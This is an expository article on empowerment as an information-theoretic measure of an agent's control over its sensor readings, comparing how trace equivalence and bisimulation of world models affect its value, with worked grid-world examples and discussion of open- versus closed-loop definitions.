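# Empowerment and the branching structure of world models

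## Empowerment, world models and when two models count as equivalent

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what its sensors later register. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a utility function that would not need redesigning for each new task, and they proposed one that depends only on how an agent's actuators (the parts with which it acts) affect its sensors through the environment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two sensor readings has one bit of empowerment, while an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero.

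Computing an agent's empowerment requires knowing what each action would lead to, including actions the agent never takes. A world model is a description that supplies this. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, point out that an agent computing its own empowerment gets only an approximation, because a poor model skews the result. Even when the models are good, two of them can predict exactly the same observations and still differ in how many states they contain, where they place chance events and when they make a choice available. If the two models give different values for empowerment, the value depends partly on the representation and not only on the agent's situation. Whether that happens depends on which version of empowerment one computes and on what makes two models equivalent, so both need exact definitions.

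### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition borrows from the theory of communication. A sender transmits a signal X, a receiver gets a signal Y, and the channel between them is a table of conditional probabilities p(y|x), the chance of receiving y when the sender transmits x. Once the sender settles how often to use each input, the mutual information is the average number of bits that Y carries about X:

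I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ], with the sum running over all pairs x, y

Here p(y) is the overall probability of receiving y. The same quantity equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits: the uncertainty about the output, less what remains of it once the input is known. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs achieves:

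C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A lamp with a faulty button is a simple example. The agent can wait, which leaves the lamp dark, or press the button, which lights the lamp half the time. If the agent presses on half of all occasions, the lamp is lit a quarter of the time, so H(Y) is about 0.811 bits. Each press leaves one bit of uncertainty and each wait leaves none, so H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is about 0.311 bits. Pressing a little less often increases the mutual information, because the press is the noisy input. The maximum is log₂(5/4), or about 0.322 bits, which the agent reaches by pressing two times in five. This maximum is the capacity of the channel. The capacity would be one bit if the button always worked and zero if it were disconnected.

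The capacity depends only on the table p(y|x), not on how often the agent actually presses the button. A second button with the same wiring would not raise it either, because the two buttons would have identical rows in the table and dividing the presses between them would not affect the lamp. Klyubin and colleagues observe more generally that if a large set of action sequences produces only two different distributions over readings, the agent may treat the set as two "meta-actions".

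For larger channels the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. Salge and colleagues set out the steps. One begins with some positive weight on every input, usually equal weights, because the algorithm can never revive an input whose weight is zero. For each input x one computes

d(x) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ], with the sum running over y

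which measures how far the outcomes of x differ from the outcomes of the current mixture. One then multiplies the weight of each input by 2 to the power d(x), rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and repeats. The weighted average of the d(x) is the running estimate of the capacity, and one stops when it no longer moves by more than a chosen threshold. For the bad button, equal weights give d = 0.415 for waiting and 0.208 for pressing. The first round therefore lowers the weight on pressing from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds bring it down to 0.4, and at that point both values of d equal the capacity, 0.322.

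### Empowerment at a state

From here on, a world model has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(x′|x,a) of moving from state x to state x′ under action a, and a sensor reading o(x) for every state x. Several states may give the same reading. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, call a model with these four parts a stochastic Moore machine. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by reward, more often speak of a Markov decision process when the agent observes the state itself, and of a partially observable Markov decision process when it may not.

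Let the agent start in state x at time t, carry out the actions a₁, …, aₙ and then look at its sensor. Multiplying the transition probabilities along each path and adding up the paths that end in a given reading yields p(s|x, a₁…aₙ), the probability of reading s after that sequence. This table is a channel with action sequences as inputs and readings as outputs. Its capacity is the n-step empowerment of x:

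Eₙ(x) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ), computed with x as the starting state

The formula of 2005 leaves the starting state implicit. Salge and colleagues make it explicit, which matters because empowerment can depend on whether the agent knows that state. Suppose two rooms each have a lever and a lamp, and raising the lever turns the lamp on in one room and off in the other. If the agent knows which room it is in, it can choose between light and dark, so its empowerment is one bit. But if it is equally likely to be in either room and senses only the lamp, both lever positions give light half the time, and the channel averaged over the two rooms has zero capacity. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with the general rule that empowerment without any knowledge of the state never exceeds the average empowerment given partial knowledge, which in turn never exceeds the average over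 known states. The cases below compute empowerment at a given starting state of the model, which is a separate matter from whether the agent could itself find out which state it occupies.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so the maximisation over p(a₁,…,aₙ) does not describe the agent's behaviour. It finds the distribution of inputs that would carry the most information through the channel, even if the agent never uses them. The bad button, for example, gives an agent 0.322 bits of empowerment even if the agent has never touched it. An agent motivated by empowerment compares the empowerment of the states it could move to, and Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution from which it acts differs from the one that achieves the capacity.

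For the same reason, the channel has to describe what follows when someone sets the actions freely. Records of past behaviour can be misleading. If an agent pulled a lever only in daylight, every recorded pull would coincide with daylight, even if the lever did nothing. A world model avoids this mistake as long as its transition probabilities are causal, which is the condition Salge and colleagues impose on the channel.

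The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or 3,125 for five steps and 9,765,625 for ten, and under noise each sequence needs its own outcome distribution. If every sequence has exactly one outcome, the iteration is unnecessary, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different reachable readings. Otherwise, long horizons require approximation. The survey describes one method of doing this, which is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and then build further sequences from their end points.

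### What goes in and what comes out

So far, "empowerment" has meant the channel capacity from fixed action sequences to one final reading. Choosing a different input or output for the channel can change the empowerment value.

The definition above is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions before taking the first. In closed-loop empowerment the inputs are policies, which can choose later actions based on what the agent has observed so far. A two-step policy consists of a first action and a rule that assigns a second action to each possible observation in between. With five actions and five possible observations, there are 25 fixed two-step sequences but 15,625 such policies. The larger number of policies is one reason why nearly all the work that Salge and colleagues reviewed was open-loop. They hypothesized that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios,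 but they also cite an example in which Capdepuy used directed information (a relative of mutual information suited to channels with feedback) to show that feedback increases empowerment.

A reactive policy can respond either to the sensor readings so far (sensor feedback) or to the full state of the model (state feedback). The two differ exactly when several states share a reading. Sensor feedback fits the spirit of the original proposal, which depends entirely on what the agent perceives. State feedback gives the policy knowledge that the agent may lack, so the resulting empowerment value is closer to what a planner with access to the model could achieve by steering the agent from outside. People who compute empowerment from a simulator can easily use state feedback without meaning to, because the simulator already contains the full state.

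The output, or result of an action, can be defined in more than one way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's second 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of turning a book's page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the page visible at the end counts, but different results if the sensations along the way count too. The paper therefore allows the final sensor reading to be replaced by any function of later events, such as the whole sequence of readings. Endpoint output means the last reading or, in some versions, the last state, while trajectory output means the whole sequence of readings or states.

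Three comparisons follow from the definitions alone and are not results from the empowerment papers. Allowing reactive policies can raise the capacity for a given output but cannot lower it, because a fixed sequence is also a policy, one that ignores its feedback. Replacing sensor feedback with state feedback can likewise raise the capacity but not lower it, because the sensor reading can be computed from the state. Trajectory output gives at least as many bits as endpoint output, because a trajectory includes its endpoint. These comparisons do not establish when the differences are greater than zero.

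Adding information to an agent's sensor can make empowerment less useful. Salge and colleagues describe an agent whose sensor also records every action it has taken. In every state, the agent can tell all its action sequences apart, so its empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of sequences and no longer distinguishes one state from another. This happens in any world when the output includes too much information about the agent's own actions.

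### Three standards of sameness

Long before anyone computed empowerment, computer scientists who verify programs and communication protocols needed criteria for when a system's actual behaviour equals its intended behaviour. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, compared eleven such criteria and ordered them by how many systems each one treats as equivalent. His later full version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen. Criteria at the linear-time end depend only on the possible sequences of actions, while those towards the branching-time end also depend on when alternatives open and close. Van Glabbeek saw the task as finding out which criterion suits which application, rather than finding a single correct one, and the same approach is sensible for empowerment.

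**Trace-set equivalence** is the coarsest criterion in his ordering. Write x –a→ x′ if action a is available in state x and can lead to x′. The traces of x are the action sequences that can succeed from there:

Tr(x) = { a₁…aₙ : x –a₁→ x₁ –a₂→ … –aₙ→ xₙ for some states x₁, …, xₙ }

States x and y are trace-set equivalent if Tr(x) = Tr(y), and two models are equivalent if their starting states are. One of van Glabbeek's counterexamples shows that equivalent processes can differ in whether they get stuck. The first process performs a, then b, and stops. The second performs a and then reaches either a state where b is possible or a state where no action is. Both have the same traces (the empty sequence, a, and ab), although only the second can get stuck after a. Van Glabbeek pictures an observer watching a display that names the current action. If the process gets stuck, the last name stays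 on the display, so the observer can't tell that the action has ended.

This definition does not use readings or probabilities. It also can't distinguish between models with the same actions unless some action is sometimes unavailable. In many ordinary world models, every action is available in every state, so every sequence of actions is a trace of every state, and all such models with the same actions are trace-set equivalent.

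**Trace-distribution equivalence** brings in readings and chance. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, treat two states as equivalent if every action sequence gives the same probabilities to every sequence of observations. In symbols, x and y are equivalent if

P(s₀,…,sₙ | x, a₁…aₙ) = P(s₀,…,sₙ | y, a₁…aₙ)

for every length n, every action sequence a₁…aₙ and every sequence of readings s₀,…,sₙ, where s₀ is the reading in the starting state. They call this simply trace equivalence; the longer name keeps it apart from van Glabbeek's notion. A tester who could restart both models as often as she liked, run any fixed sequence of actions and count the readings would never find a difference between them.

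**Bisimulation** is the finest of van Glabbeek's criteria. In its original form, without probabilities, it is a relation between states such that if one of two related states can make a move, the other can make a move with the same action, and the resulting states are also related. The two processes above fail this criterion because the second can reach a stuck state after the action a, while the first cannot.

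Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, carried the idea over to systems with chance. For a world model it takes the following form. An equivalence relation R on the states is a bisimulation if, whenever x R y,

o(x) = o(y), and P(C|x,a) = P(C|y,a) for every action a and every class C of R

where P(C|x,a) is the total probability of moving from x into any state of C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. To compare two models, one lays them side by side and treats them as a single model with two starting states. Only the probabilities of whole classes have to match. If u, v and w are related to one another, a state that moves to u or v with probability 1/2 each can be bisimilar to one that moves to w with certainty.

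An old complaint about bisimulation is that it draws distinctions nobody could observe. Its usual test requires an observer who can copy a machine mid-run and make every chance outcome occur in some copy. Milner, who devised the test, imagined that the weather decides the outcomes and that the observer controls the weather. Larsen and Skou instead assumed that every transition has some probability, so an observer who repeats the experiment often enough can be nearly sure of having seen them all. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, as van Glabbeek reports, objected that such powers are unrealistic. The complaint applies to some extent to empowerment too, because an agent that lives through its world once cannot copy its situation partway through. But empowerment depends on what could happen, and anyone who computes it from a model can follow every branch.

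Bisimilar states are always trace-distribution equivalent. This follows by induction on the number of actions, because the current readings agree and so do the probabilities of entering each class, which leaves the same argument with one action fewer. The converse holds if, in both models, no two states in the same model share a reading, since each reading then identifies the state and the probabilities of the readings determine the transitions. It can fail when states share readings, because the readings then don't show all of the branching. Castro and colleagues likewise find that the relationship between the two notions changes with the amount and kind of partial observability.

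### Merging equivalent states

Bisimulation can be used to make models smaller. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for this, adapted from older ones for minimising automata. It can start by putting states with the same reading in the same block. If two states in a block differ, under some action, in their probability of moving into some other block, the algorithm splits the block to separate them, and it continues until no block needs splitting. States left in the same block are bisimilar, and no coarser division of the states would satisfy both conditions for bisimulation.

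Merging each of the final blocks into a single state produces the quotient model. Let f(x) be the block that contains x. The quotient has the readings and transition probabilities

ō(f(x)) = o(x) and P̄(C|f(x),a) = Σ P(x′|x,a), with the sum running over the states x′ in C

One can pick any x from a block, since all its members give the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues require these same two equations of a dynamics-preserving map from a detailed model to an abstract one, and they call the requirement "deliberately strong". Models learned from data will seldom meet it exactly. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, reviews a line of work that replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance, so that one can merge nearly bisimilar states and bound the resulting error.

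Refinement goes in the opposite direction, replacing a model with one that draws more distinctions among readings, actions, states or moments. Some refinements only add duplicates, which Dean and Givan's algorithm would merge again. But if the agent gains a sensor value that can actually occur, the new model is no longer bisimilar or trace-distribution equivalent to the old one. It remains trace-set equivalent, because that criterion doesn't depend on readings. A new choice point can break trace-set equivalence too, if it changes which action sequences can succeed.

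Capacity depends only on the channel, so two models must give equal empowerment whenever the same inputs lead to the same outcome probabilities in both. But different versions of empowerment use different channels. The inputs may be action sequences or policies, the policies may react to readings or to states, and the outcome may be a single reading, a single state or a whole history. Models that are equivalent in one sense may therefore share one of these channels but not another. For each of the three senses of equivalence, we need to determine which versions of empowerment give equal values on equivalent models.

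## A grid world in which every move succeeds

In the simplest world models, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. One example is a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The agent can step north, south, east or west or stay where it is, and a step into the outer wall leaves it in place. Its sensor reports its position, so every state has a different reading. In such a world, empowerment can be computed by counting cells.

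### Counting endpoints

In the grid, the action sequence fixes the final position, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(Y), the entropy of the final position. If the agent can end up in N different cells, that entropy is at most log₂ N, and it equals log₂ N when all N cells are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each cell and giving the chosen sequences equal weight. Therefore

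Eₙ(x) = log₂ N, where N is the number of different readings the agent can reach from x in n steps

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a lemma and credits it to the 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani.

On an open grid, four cells lie one step from the agent, eight lie two steps away and 4k lie k steps away. Including the starting cell, 2n² + 2n + 1 cells lie within n steps, a formula that Klyubin and colleagues gave in 2005. An agent in the middle can therefore reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits of empowerment. By the same kind of count, which is not in their paper, the agent can reach 21 cells from a corner (4.39 bits) and 36 cells from the middle of a wall (5.17 bits).

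The equal weights apply to the endpoints, not the action sequences. Of the 3,125 five-step sequences, 221 return the agent to its starting cell and only one takes it five cells north. If the agent chose among all the sequences with equal probability, its final position would carry only 5.07 bits of information about its choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a starker example, in which 99 of 100 actions have the same result and the other has a different one. Choosing among those actions with equal probability yields less than a tenth of a bit, while the capacity is one bit.

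Empowerment depends on the action set. If the agent loses the option of staying put, five moves from the middle always take it to a cell of the opposite chessboard colour, so it reaches only 36 of the 61 cells and its empowerment drops to 5.17 bits. In the corner its empowerment doesn't change, because it can still stay in place by pushing against the wall.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that empowerment in such grids grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, with a jump whenever the horizon becomes long enough for the agent to reach something it can manipulate. In a closed room, a long enough horizon makes empowerment the same everywhere. Twenty steps are enough to get from any cell of the 11 by 11 grid to any other, so at horizons of 20 or more, all 121 cells have an empowerment of 6.92 bits.

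### Why feedback and branching make no difference here

When an agent follows a deterministic reactive policy from a known start, the policy determines the first action, the world determines the resulting reading, the policy then determines the second action, and so on to the end. Each policy therefore carries out one particular action sequence. There are far more policies than sequences, but the extra policies duplicate existing rows of the channel's table and, like the second lamp button, don't raise the capacity. A policy that chooses at random adds a mixture of existing rows, which doesn't raise the capacity either. Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are therefore equal, whether the policy sees readings or states. This argument and the others under this heading are elementary derivations, not published results.

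The agent does have to know where it starts. In the two rooms with oppositely wired levers, an agent that doesn't know which room it is in has no open-loop empowerment over the lamp, however many moves it plans. With feedback, it can raise the lever, see whether the lamp lights, and then set the lever for whichever result it wants. This gives it one bit of empowerment after two steps, although nothing in either room is random.

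The two finer equivalences, trace-distribution equivalence and bisimulation, also coincide. Suppose x and y are trace-distribution equivalent, so that every action sequence produces the same readings from both. Let action a take x to x′ and y to y′. If some later sequence produced different readings from x′ and y′, then a followed by that sequence would produce different readings from x and y. So x′ and y′ are equivalent too, and the relation satisfies the definition of bisimulation. The proof works even if several states share a reading. It fails when an action can lead to two different states, because there is no single x′ to compare with a single y′. Branching can make a difference only when the transitions are random or the starting state is uncertain.

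States that are equivalent in either of these senses lead to the same set of readings, so they have the same empowerment over readings. States with equal trace sets can differ in empowerment, even in this simple world. Every action is available in every cell, so the corner and the middle allow the same action sequences, yet their empowerment differs by 1.54 bits. Equal empowerment also doesn't imply equal trace sets. If blocked steps were modeled as unavailable instead of ineffective, the agent's possible action sequences would change, but it could still reach 21 cells from the corner.

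Even in a deterministic world, empowerment depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the whole path rather than just the last cell, all 3,125 sequences from the middle produce different outcomes, which gives 11.61 bits. From the corner there are 751 different paths, which gives 9.55 bits.

### Moving towards the most empowered state

Empowerment becomes a motivation when the agent uses it to choose actions. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes the greedy rule that most of the experiments use. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and computes that state's empowerment. It takes the action that leads to the highest value, then repeats the calculation from its new position.

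If the agent stays in the corner of the grid, it can reach 21 cells within five steps. A step along either wall raises the number to 26, and a step away from that wall then raises it to 32. The agent continues this way until it reaches the middle cell, where it stays. In a larger room it would stop before reaching the middle, because every cell far enough from the walls has 61 cells within five steps, and the rule ranks them equally.

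In their 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment over two kinds of grid without running an agent that acted on it. The maps show where an agent seeking empowerment would go. One grid was unbounded and contained a box. When the box was immovable, five-step empowerment fell slightly near it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. An agent right beside the box cannot enter the box's cell and can no longer reach two cells further along the same row within five steps. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment instead rose towards the box and peaked at 7.79 bits, or a little over 220 combinations of agent and box positions.

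When the agent could push the box but not sense it, the map was flat at 5.93 bits, as if there were no box. Bisimulation explains this, although the paper does not put it that way. The box never hinders the agent or affects its readings, so two states that differ only in where the box is are bisimilar. Merging all such states gives the empty grid. An immovable box, by contrast, affects where the agent can go, and the map was the same whether or not the agent could sense it.

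Klyubin and colleagues' other grid was a 10 by 10 maze. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells from which the shortest routes to all other cells were shorter on average. This result comes from one maze, and they expected the pattern to fail if, for example, a predator moved in.

Jung and colleagues applied the greedy rule to physical control problems in simulation. In the first, a pole hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The agent had five motor settings and looked three steps ahead, which makes 125 action sequences. It had no instruction to raise the pole, but it swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the full 20-second run. Its movements nearly matched those of a controller computed to raise the pole as fast as possible. In another problem, a bicycle stayed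 upright from a wide range of starting angles. The acrobot, a two-link figure hanging from a bar and powered only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it.

The designers' choices helped the agent. A pole's position is continuous, so without noise almost every action sequence would end in a slightly different state, and all states would have the same maximal empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise, which makes nearby outcomes harder to tell apart, and tuned its size and the horizon for each problem by trial and error. One of the acrobot's three actions was a ready-made controller for balancing in a handstand. The controller works only close to that position, so it can't explain the swing-up, but the agent did not have to discover how to balance there.

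In another experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's dynamics as it acted, and it settled into its final behaviour after three episodes. RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores thoroughly and then minimises a stated cost, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space, but eventually reached a somewhat lower cost. The difference in speed can't be attributed to empowerment alone, because the two agents learned different kinds of model and RMAX also had to discover the costs.

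An agent can also make a state more empowered by changing its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put agents into a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. They measured the agent's location at the end of a sequence of actions, so an agent gained empowerment by making more places accessible. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures. In a world with hazards, the agent altered the terrain in ways that kept it alive and made more of the world accessible.

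With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences to check. Salge and colleagues instead tried m sequences at random and counted the different endpoints. If a random sequence reaches endpoint s with probability p(s), the number of endpoints found is on average

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ], with the sum running over all endpoints s

Random sampling easily misses endpoints that few sequences reach, so the estimate tends to be too low. For the middle of the open grid, the formula predicts that a hundred random sequences find about 33 of the 61 cells. The 2018 paper gives the example of a bridge that an agent can cross only by a few precise moves. Random sampling may miss the bridge, and the agent then undervalues the route to everything on the other side. The paper proposes a tree search that samples more often from opening moves that have already led to new endpoints.

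### Are empowered states useful for many goals?

All these experiments rest on the idea that an agent with no task yet should go where it will be well placed for whatever task comes. In the open grid, if a goal is drawn at random from the 121 cells, the chance that the agent can reach it within five steps is the number of cells within reach divided by 121, which is 50% from the middle and 17% from a corner. Ranking states by five-step empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by this chance. But the match depends on all goals being equally likely. If the goal is always the same corner cell, an agent that waits there succeeds every time, while an agent in the middle cannot reach it in five steps.

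Jung and colleagues argued that an empowered position is a good guess for an agent whose goal is still unknown. They conceded that maximizing empowerment won't make an agent hold a pole at an arbitrary angle or find a particular cell in a maze. Their successes came in problems where the goal was to stay in control, which is close to what empowerment measures.

Ji and colleagues turned the intuition into theorems. They compute empowerment with reactive policies, which they call skills, and take as the outcome the state the agent occupies when the run ends. The run ends at a random time, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how long it tends to last. Let P(x) be the set of all distributions over final states that the agent can bring about from x. Their centrality theorem is

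E(x) = min over q of max over p in P(x) of D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)] is the distance from p to q that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also uses. In words, one looks for the distribution q whose greatest distance from anything the agent can bring about is as small as possible. That distance is the empowerment, so empowerment is the radius of the set P(x). The faulty lamp button was a small instance: at the best mixture, waiting and pressing were both 0.322 bits away. With a fixed horizon of five steps in the open grid, q gives equal probability to all 61 cells, and ending in any one cell for certain is log₂ 61 bits away from it.

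The theorem applies a standard result about channel capacity to the set P(x). "Central" here means that the agent can bring about widely differing futures, not necessarily that it is in the middle of the room. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a key at the end of a hallway opens further areas. Their agent is most empowered in the middle of the grid while holding the key, and it fetches the key before going there. In an 8 by 8 grid divided by a wall with one gap, empowerment over long horizons was highest around the gap.

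Their adaptation theorem deals with goals. The agent, in state x, learns a reward for every state and picks whichever of its skills has the highest expected reward. The rewards come from an isotropic prior, a distribution that favours no state over another: each state's reward is an independent normal variable with mean zero. Let J(x) be the average reward of the best skill over many such draws, and I the mutual information between skill and final state. Then

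J(x) ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8 and I in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of these)

or about 0.34 units of reward per bit. The proof compares one skill with the average of all of them. The best skill is at least as good as either, so its expected reward is at least half the typical gap between the two. Mutual information can be high only if the skills lead to clearly different outcomes, and in that case the gap is large.

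This guarantee is loose. If two skills each lead with certainty to their own target, the formulas give a true J of 0.80 and a guaranteed value of 0.34. For sixteen skills and targets, they give 7.1 and 1.4.

A lower bound also does not imply that the more empowered of two states is better to be in. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample. In one state, two actions lead reliably to two targets, so empowerment is one bit. In another, three actions each hit their own target with probability 23/30 and otherwise land on one of the other two, so empowerment is 0.57 bits. They find that the less empowered state is better for adaptation. Recalculating the example shows that this depends on their scaling, which makes rewards more variable where there are more targets (they chose it so that splitting a state into copies would not affect returns). With equally variable rewards, the less empowered state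 is slightly worse, with an average best reward of 0.55 against 0.56. It is better again if its three actions hit their targets with probability 0.8, which raises its average best reward to 0.59 while its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

The guarantee weakens when the reward prior is anisotropic, meaning that rewards vary more in some respects than in others. Ji and colleagues show that one must multiply the bound by the square root of the smallest variance that any weighted combination of the (rescaled) rewards can have. If some combination never varies, the bound is zero. Adaptation itself can also be zero. In a hall with K doors, each leading to its own room, the agent has γ log₂ K bits of empowerment, which grows without limit as one adds doors. But if the reward varies between draws and is always the same in every room, the agent's choice of room doesn't affect its reward. In continuous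 worlds, the guarantee can fail even for smooth rewards that differ from place to place, because a model can have any number of distinguishable outcomes within a tiny region.

The hypothesis that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals has therefore been proved only for an agent that has no idea which states will matter. The pendulum, bicycle and acrobot examples do not show that it holds in other cases, because losing control was itself the failure in all three.

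## A grid world with random resets: fixed plans against reactive policies

When outcomes depend on chance, reactive policies can give an agent more empowerment than fixed sequences. Suppose the faulty lamp button is changed so that each press toggles the lamp half the time, and the lamp keeps its setting between presses. The agent starts in the dark and has two steps. Every fixed sequence with at least one press leaves the lamp lit half the time, so open-loop empowerment is still 0.322 bits. An agent that watches the lamp can press once and then press again only if the lamp is still dark, which leaves it lit three times in four. Its closed-loop empowerment is 0.558 bits.

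Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid world in which feedback also changes which places rank highest.

### A checkerboard that punishes wrong moves

The world consists of a narrow corridor and an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour, only left and right are safe, and on the other, only up and down. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to the top-left corner, where the corridor lies. The agent has only a small chance of escaping that corner at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

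Chance alone therefore never resets the agent. An agent that observes its position notices when a move fails and picks an action that suits the cell it is still on, so it can always avoid falling. If the agent instead follows a fixed sequence, it takes the next action even after a failed move, when that action is wrong for its cell.

Gregor and colleagues do not say how often safe moves fail. If one in ten fails, a 20-step plan that alternates between horizontal and vertical moves has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of running without interruption. About 1% of the time, only the last move fails and the agent stops one cell short. In all other cases, it ends up in the corner. In a large enough square, these plans can reach 121 different cells, because ten horizontal moves allow 11 possible columns and ten vertical moves allow 11 possible rows. Empowerment would therefore be log₂ 121 ≈ 6.92 bits if plans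 always worked. Because plans usually end in the same corner, open-loop empowerment is about 0.93 bits, ignoring the small chance that the agent escapes the corner.

A reactive agent in the same position has at least nearly 6 bits of empowerment. It can head for any of 64 separate two-by-two blocks of cells, and it reaches even the farthest one in time on 99.8% of attempts. It can't stand still once it arrives, but it can circle safely inside the block until the 20 steps end. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

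Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute open-loop empowerment exactly for every location and for sequences of one to six steps. It was low in the square, and it fell as the sequences got longer. It was highest in the corridor. An agent that followed the greedy rule with these values would leave the square and stay in the corridor, although it could move around the square safely if it based each step on what it observed. They argue that an agent with reactive policies prefers the centre of the square, but the evidence for this is less direct. A learning algorithm found policies that led safely to different parts of the square, but the paper has no exact map of closed-loop empowerment to compare with the open-loop one.

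### Does empowerment grow quadratically?

Gregor and colleagues claim that closed-loop empowerment in the square grows "quadratically with the option length", where an option is a reactive policy that eventually stops. They don't give a unit, but it can't be bits. The number of cells within n steps grows only quadratically, which corresponds to roughly 2 log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of steps adds about two bits. The claim makes sense only for the number of states the agent can reach at will. They use that scale elsewhere in the paper, when they convert empowerment into an approximate number of states.

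For example, they use it to compare fixed and reactive agents in ordinary grids without traps, where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The table gives their numbers of states, with the equivalent in bits in brackets.

| World | Steps | Fixed sequences | Reactive policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 (1.9) | 12.6 (3.7) |
| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 (2.0) | 15.1 (3.9) |
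| Four rooms, size 9 | 9 | 2.4 (1.3) | 8.4 (3.1) |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 (1.7) | 19.0 (4.2) |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 (2.2) | 45.9 (5.5) |

In the four-room worlds, the number of states for reactive policies grew somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of steps (5.5-fold against 7.7-fold). In the open grid, doubling the number of steps made little difference, presumably because the agent was already running into the walls. All these values come from trained agents, not exact calculation. Some of the gap between the columns could reflect how well each agent learned, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap that reaches a factor of ten.

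### Two definitions of closed-loop empowerment

Under the definition used so far, each policy Π is a single input, and closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of I(Π; outcome) over all distributions of policies. The choice of policy cannot depend on anything that happens later, so any information the outcome carries about the policy must come from the policy's effects.

The other definition, from Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis of 2011, uses the actions themselves. Let Aₜ be the agent's action at step t and Oₜ the reading that follows it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give Capdepuy's formula as the maximum, over all reactive agents, of

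I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁), with the sum running over t from 1 to n

This sum is the directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next reading beyond what the earlier readings revealed.

Ordinary mutual information between actions and readings would not work here. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays dark at random after the first step and then keeps that setting. The agent has two buttons, neither connected to anything. At the second step it presses the left button if the lamp is lit and the right button if the lamp is dark. Its actions and the lamp's setting now have one bit of mutual information, so maximising ordinary mutual information over reactive policies would credit the agent with one bit of empowerment, even though it has no influence on the lamp.

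Both definitions of closed-loop empowerment give zero for the unconnected buttons. Every policy leaves the lamp lit half the time, so the outcome carries no information about the policy. The directed information from the agent to the lamp is also zero, because the agent's first action comes before the lamp is set, and by the second step the earlier reading has already revealed the setting. Abel and colleagues cite a conservation law, which Massey and Massey proved in 2005, that the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information in each direction. The one bit of mutual information here therefore flows entirely from the lamp to the agent.

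Each term of the sum has to include all the actions so far, not just the latest one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two binary actions. The first reading is always 0, and the second is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent chooses both actions at random, neither action alone gives any information about the reading after it, so the one-step terms add up to zero. But the two actions together determine the second reading, so the directed information is one bit.

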